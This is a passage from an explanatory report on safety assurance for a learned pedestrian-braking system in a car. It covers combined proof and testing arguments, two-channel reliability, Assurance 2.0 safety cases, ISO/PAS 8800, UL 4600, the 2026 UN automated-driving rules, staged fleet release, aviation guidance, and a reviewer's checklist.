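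Popov's objection is strong against carrying a rate over to new conditions. Engineers then need to list the conditions that affect the risk and might change in frequency. They still don't need to list the ways the system can fail within each condition. If the mix of conditions stays the same, the total rate also covers conditions nobody has named.

### Proof for one part, testing for the rest

A combined claim can use a proof where one is possible and a statistical bound elsewhere. The basic method divides the inputs into parts, multiplies each part's failure rate by its share of use, and adds the results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies this method to classifiers by dividing their inputs into small cells (62,500 in a simple two-dimensional example). It estimates each cell's failure rate by sampling, but engineers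 could instead use zero for any cell where they have proved that no failures occur.

For the braking car, the target is one collision per million encounters. Suppose a proof covers upright pedestrians in ordinary daylight, who make up 90 per cent of encounters, and engineers test the other 10 per cent. They allow each part half the target:

1. The proof fails if the network's distance estimate for a real image falls outside the range that the verifier allowed. If this happens with probability q, then 0.9q must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so q can be at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.
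2. If the car fails in the remaining encounters with probability r, then 0.1r must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so r can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.
3. To be 95 per cent confident of both limits together, the engineers need 97.5 per cent confidence in each. That takes 3.7/q and 3.7/r trials without a failure instead of 3/q and 3/r, or about 6.6 million and 740,000 trials.

For the 6.6 million trials, the engineers can use any pedestrian whose distance they can measure, including people on the pavement who are never in danger, provided that the network performs about as well on them as on people in the road. If each of the 50 test cars passes 20 suitable people an hour, collecting the trials will take 11 months. The same cars would need more than 80 years to drive the 30 million hours required to test the whole car.

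The saving in testing time depends on staging the other 740,000 trials on test tracks, which would take two years at 1,000 a day. Difficult encounters occur only once per 100 hours on public roads, so collecting that many there would take 74 million hours, more than twice as long as testing the whole car.

But engineers can stage only the conditions they have thought of. If one encounter in 10,000 belongs to neither part and the car always fails in it, the collision rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per encounter, a hundred times the target. The joined claim therefore makes listed conditions easier to deal with, but unlisted ones still need random sampling on real streets.

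The 2021 paper has the same difficulty with cells that contain no data. It treats the network's most common answer in such a cell as correct, on the assumption that the network does better than guessing. A network that missed every pedestrian in the cell would then get a perfect score there.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs. It groups past inputs into boxes by the features the network extracts from them, then accepts the network's decisions on inputs in boxes with a good record and rejects those in boxes with a bad one. Engineers would separately bound the error rate within each box and how often inputs fall outside every box. The paper leaves the formula for combining these bounds to future work. Glare would still be a problem, because an image of a washed-out pedestrian might land in the box for empty streets, which has an excellent record.

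### A statistical bound inside a proof

Engineers can also measure the errors that a perception contract must allow for, then prove that the car stays safe with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and uses a neural network to estimate its position from images.

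They divided the hill into stretches and recorded the network's largest error on each stretch in 1,500 simulated journeys. For every stretch they chose an error limit that only a small share of journeys should exceed, with these shares adding up to 5 per cent. They then calculated the region the car could reach if the errors stayed within these limits. A new journey has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying inside that region.

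Dividing the hill into seven stretches made this region 21 per cent smaller than the best result with limits that varied over time, but increased computing time from 48 to 256 hours. Of 2,000 further journeys, 95.2 per cent stayed within the error limits.

The guarantee holds only if new journeys resemble those used to set the limits. The team tested the network on blurred images, a kind it hadn't seen in training, but they set the limits on similarly blurred images. The experiment is good evidence that the method can cope with a weak network, but it doesn't test what happens when conditions change after the limits are set. A 95 per cent guarantee is also far too weak for the braking car. To allow only one journey in a million to exceed the limits, this method needs at least 999,999 recorded journeys.

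Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, start from a known probability distribution of inputs and calculate proven bounds on the probability that the network's output is safe. Their program looks for input regions that it can prove safe or unsafe. If the safe regions contain 97 per cent of the probability and the unsafe ones 1 per cent, the probability of a safe output must lie between 97 and 99 per cent. The program can narrow this range by dividing the undecided regions further. But the guarantee holds only for the assumed distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of images on a city street.

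### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

The best-developed joined claim comes from nuclear engineering. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has two systems that can each shut it down independently, a complex one that runs on software and a much simpler hard-wired one. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what assessors can claim for such a pair.

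Tests give the probability pA that the complex channel, A, fails when needed. Assessors estimate the probability pB that the simple channel, B, has any fault that could make it fail. The pair can fail only if B has such a fault, and in that case Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that B fails whenever A does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most pA × pB.

This multiplication is valid even though multiplying the failure rates of two networks is not. Whether B contains a fault doesn't vary between encounters, so it provides no information about whether A will fail in a particular one.

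Assessors still have to allow for problems that affect both channels, such as a wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these and suggest 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common causes. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

In the braking car, A could be the camera and network, which miss a fraction 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ of people, and B could be a radar with a proved checker. If pB is 10⁻², the product of the two is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, below the target of 10⁻⁶. Adding C brings the total to about 10⁻⁵, ten times the target. A more thorough proof of the checker would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about causes common to both channels.

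"Perfect" is also a demanding standard because it applies to the whole channel. A radar that occasionally overlooks a person isn't perfect, even if its code is. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail extremely rarely and is a more plausible description of a sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby use an Airbus A340 to show how a common cause can defeat an independent monitor. In February 2005, two of its engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps couldn't transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer, possibly to prevent false alarms, ignored that device's alarms unless both fuel-control computers had failed.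 The braking car would have a similar weakness if its designers let the main software overrule the radar to avoid needless braking.

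## Combining the paradigms in one safety case

Each paradigm can support part of an argument that the braking car is safe. A safety case combines these parts and must also show that together they leave no failure unaddressed.

### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, note that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Engineers therefore break it down until they reach claims they can check.

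Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, makes each step of this breakdown explicit. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list its five kinds of step. For the braking car, they might look like this:

1. Concretion makes a claim precise. "The car is acceptably safe" becomes "late or missing braking causes at most 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per hour on city streets by day".
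2. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. The engineers set separate limits for hardware faults, known triggering conditions and unknown ones.
3. Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent one that is easier to support. A claim about people in the road becomes a claim about dummies on a test track.
4. Calculation derives a value, here by adding the three limits.
5. Evidence incorporation attaches a result to a claim, such as a log of three million encounters without a miss.

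Each step needs a side claim to justify it. The second step assumes that every collision belongs to one of the three groups. If the engineers left out the unknown conditions, this side claim would be false and the total would cover only the failures somebody had listed. The third step assumes that the network responds to dummies as it does to people. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that people often omit side claims from an outline to keep it short, so a reviewer may have to ask for them.

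The car's other hazard, braking without cause, needs a top claim of its own.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it.

Suppose the engineers claim that the network misses fewer than one person in a million in ordinary daylight. Missing three wheelchair users in a thousand track tests would rebut the claim. If the engineers compiled their log of three million encounters by searching for people the network had detected, anyone the network missed would be absent, and the log would look perfect however bad the network was. This flaw in the log would undercut the claim without showing that it is false.

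Under Assurance 2.0, engineers must answer a defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. They could answer the defeater about the log by fitting the test cars with a lidar and having people count the pedestrians independently. A second team can look for more defeaters by writing a counter-case, an argument that the car is unsafe.

The main branches of the case might be as follows, with one possible defeater for each:

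| Sub-claim | Paradigm | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults cause at most 1 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour | Functional safety | Component failure rates and fault injection | A self-test relies on the part that has failed |
| The braking code commands 6 m/s² whenever the reported distance is too short | Formal verification | A proof that a separate program has checked | The road is too slippery for the car to brake that hard |
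| Known conditions cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour | SOTIF and probabilistic | A ban on driving in low sun, and three million daylight encounters without a miss | The log omits people the network missed |
| Unknown conditions cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour | SOTIF and probabilistic | The rate at which new types of event appear | New types do more harm than the engineers assumed |

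Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. A proof of the braking code can come close to this standard, but the last sub-claim cannot, because discovering an unknown condition could overturn it. The engineers should list this doubt as an accepted risk, even if their search has gone well.

Chen and colleagues try to make safety cases more complete. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then examine each stage under six headings from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings can help a team notice, for example, that it has no evidence about the people who labelled the images. But the team still has to think of the specific items under each heading, such as yellow raincoats under "environment".

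### Dividing the risk

The three limits in the table add up to the target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. This split is an example, and some of the limits are much better supported than others.

The hardware figure matches ISO 26262's target for ASIL D and has the best support, because engineers can measure how often components fail.

The figure for known conditions assumes that the car stays off the road in low sun. The event tree then gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, just within the limit, and the log of three million encounters supports the miss rate it uses for ordinary light. But the tree also assumes that half the people the network misses jump clear. If only a quarter did, the collision rate would be 7.4 × 10⁻⁸, and this branch would exceed its share.

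The figure for unknown conditions has the weakest support. It is what was left after the engineers allocated the other two shares. To support it by counting collisions, they would need 75 million hours without one, or 25 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars. They could instead count new types of event, again assuming that one in 100 leads to a collision. New types could then appear at most once in 250,000 hours, and the 50 test cars could support that rate by driving for 25 months without meeting a new type. But nobody can measure this ratio for events that haven't happened yet, and if one new type in ten led to a collision, the same record would support a limit of only 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the whole budget.

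The budget allocates nothing to errors in conventional software. A proof can justify this for the braking code. For other code, such as the code that scales images, functional safety provides evidence of careful development but no failure rate, so a cautious team would reserve some of the budget for it.

Doubts also add up. If the engineers are 95 per cent confident in each of the three limits, their confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 per cent. A further 10 per cent doubt about the one-in-100 assumption could reduce it to 75 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the arithmetic for combining such doubts as a research topic. Assessors often just judge that they have reduced a doubt far enough to ignore it.

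### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), divides the risks of learned components between the two older standards. Engineers adapt ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the braking network's weights. They extend ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies, as in the case of the woman in the glare. The specification also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that optimises an engine. It leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle.

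In the specification's introduction, ISO acknowledges that AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly for anyone to set detailed requirements that would make the residual risk acceptably low. The specification therefore gives principles that each project has to use to construct its own assurance argument. A company that follows the specification will have such an argument, but a reviewer still has to judge whether it is sound.

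For learned components, it adds three main things:

- Data: the dataset gets a life cycle of its own, including a safety analysis, requirements, verification, validation and maintenance. If the analysis found too few wheelchair users in the braking network's training images, the engineers could set a minimum number and check that the new data met it.
- The model: engineers derive safety requirements for the model and limit how often its outputs are insufficient. For a pedestrian who comes into view 40 metres ahead, "no more than 50 missed images in a row" is a requirement they can test, unlike "detect every person".
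- Operation: engineers collect data from cars in use, evaluate the risk and periodically reassess the assurance argument. After retraining, they validate and approve the network again before they install it. A team that retrains every month therefore has to do this every month.

The specification also analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and gives an example assurance argument. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

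UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, has a wider scope because it covers the whole autonomous product. According to Shinde and colleagues, the 2023 edition covers safety case development, the transparency of the system's behaviour and assurance of the complete system. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards standards that set high-level objectives and let engineers decide how to show they have met them. For the braking car, UL 4600 would help most with the overall case, and ISO/PAS 8800 with the branches about the network. Neither standard specifies a target collision rate.

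### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two sets of rules with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, likely including EU members and Japan, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, such as the United States and China, can turn into national law. Both cover systems at Level 3 or above that perform the entire driving task. They would apply to the braking car, but not to an emergency brake that assists a human driver.

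The rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They don't name the four paradigms, so the last column of this table is an interpretation:

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Paradigm it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage risks throughout the system's life and submit to audits | Mainly functional safety |
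| Response to failures | Provide a safe fallback | Functional safety |
| Scenario analysis | Cover reasonably foreseeable conditions | SOTIF |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible | SOTIF and probabilistic |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence to an authority or assessor | Potentially all four |
| Monitoring and reporting | Track performance in service and report significant safety events | Probabilistic and SOTIF |

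Gardner (2026) points out in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single kind of test is sufficient. Manufacturers have no separate duty to use formal verification, but they can use proofs as evidence in the safety case.

Manufacturers have to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, so an auditor can insist that they cover low sun and wheelchairs but can hardly fault them for overlooking something nobody foresaw. Reporting in service is meant to catch such cases, but it may have gaps. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April 2026, noted that manufacturers didn't have to report a fallback manoeuvre that ended with the car stopped in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that blocked a fire engine might therefore go unreported.

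#### A competent and careful human driver

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed amendment to UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They could use a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour or combine several approaches, and no approach would count as better than the others.

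The choice could decide whether the braking car passes. Suppose its maker compares it with a model driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, this driver needs 30.3 metres to stop. The car, with a delay of half a second, needs 23.3 metres. It does better whenever both detect the pedestrian at the same moment, but this comparison leaves out the people the network misses.

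A comparison of crash rates would include those misses, but a car could beat a benchmark like Waymo's, which includes drunk drivers, and still be worse than a careful driver. The proposed guidance therefore calls for selecting data on human drivers carefully. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in safety cases for AI generally, which often argue that a system is no worse than a baseline that nobody formally certified.

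#### When the rules take effect

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet. This formal timetable is longer than the month or so reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

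The global template has no equivalent date, because each country must first complete its own rule-making. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that decides it is unable to adopt the template must give its reasons in writing. China published its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

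The guidance will probably arrive after the binding rules. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules it for possible adoption in March 2027, so authorities may have to judge safety cases for the first few weeks without an agreed interpretation of what counts as enough evidence.

### Releasing the car in stages

Much of the evidence about unknown conditions can come only from driving, so engineers can't have all of it before release. Staged release limits the harm in the meantime, because a small fleet has to build a good record before the company may run a larger one.

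Suppose the car's true collision rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target. Fifty cars driving a combined 30,000 hours in the first month would hit 0.3 people on average. If the company released 1,000 cars at once, they would hit 30 people in a year.

Bishop and colleagues formalised this approach as "confidence bootstrapping". They tie each stage to a cautious estimate of the probability that the cars will get through a limited future period without a failure, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes. The estimate comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing. A simplified version works as follows:

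1. Before release, the assessor has confidence θ that the collision rate is negligible. Otherwise, the car has some unknown rate λ.
2. The fleet drives t hours without a collision.
3. The probability that the next n hours will also be free of collisions is (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t+n)))/(θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)).
4. The assessor uses the value of λ that makes this probability lowest. A much higher rate would probably have caused a collision already, and a much lower one would probably not cause any in the next stage.

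This gives the following minimum probabilities that the next stage will be free of collisions:

| Length of the next stage | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the hours driven so far | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| The same as the hours driven so far | 97.4% | 83% |
| Ten times the hours driven so far | 93% | 60% |

Before the fleet has driven, the minimum chance of a clean stage is θ. Afterwards, even an assessor who started with little confidence can be fairly confident that a short stage will be clean. With θ = 0.9, a company that wanted at least a 99 per cent chance of a clean stage could increase its total hours by about 29 per cent each time. It would take 27 stages to get from 30,000 hours to 30 million, compared with ten if the company doubled the total each time.

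As with any road test, a fleet that moves to a new city or installs a retrained network can't simply keep adding to its old total. The company also has to choose what counts as a failure. Waymo linked no collisions to the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, so a rule that counted only collisions would have let the fleet keep growing. A rule that also counted illegal passes and new types of event would have given the company an earlier reason to stop.

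### How aviation authorities approach learned components

Aviation has less room for staged release. Failures that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than about one per billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, verifying that rate directly by testing would take three billion hours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on uses that keep a person involved, and its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The braking car acts without human supervision, so it would fall into a third, more autonomous level outside the guidance. EASA's central idea, learning assurance, is similar to the approach in ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers define the operational design domain, check that the data represent it, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and remains stable. In November 2025,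 EASA published its first draft specifications on AI trustworthiness for public comment.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes in service, from AI that continues to learn. It favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The braking network's weights are frozen, so it would count as learned AI, the easier category, but its task is far from low-risk.

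The aviation authorities' approach differs from the UN rules mainly in what it allows while the evidence is incomplete. The UN rules let a manufacturer argue for a fully driverless car and then require monitoring. The aviation authorities begin by restricting the role of the learned component, so that a pilot or a conventional system can compensate for its mistakes. That reduces the need to list every way the network may fail, provided the pilot notices the mistake in time.

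### A checklist for reviewers

A safety case can cite every relevant standard and still leave much of the failure surface unexamined. A reviewer should be suspicious in the following situations:

1. The company offers conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 as proof that the network's residual risk is acceptable. The reviewer should ask for the project's own argument.
2. The network has an ASIL but no measured miss rate. The numerical target that comes with an ASIL covers only hardware.
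3. The argument covers "all identified hazards" and has no branch for the others. The missing side claim is that the engineers have identified every hazard that matters.
4. The limit for unknown conditions equals the target minus everything else. The reviewer should ask what result would have made the engineers choose a higher figure.
5. The engineers report that they tested 100 per cent of their scenarios but don't report how often new types still appear.
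6. Nobody has compared the conditions in a proof with the operational design domain.
7. The record of misses comes from the network's own detections, or from a second network that reads the same camera.
8. Most of the test hours come from earlier software, and the case assumes without evidence that the update made nothing worse.
9. The engineers have marked every defeater as resolved and accepted none as a residual risk. They may have written the case after making the decisions, which Chen and colleagues say sometimes happens with safety-case diagrams.
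10. The company can't name an event, short of a death, that would make it reduce the fleet or take the cars off the road.
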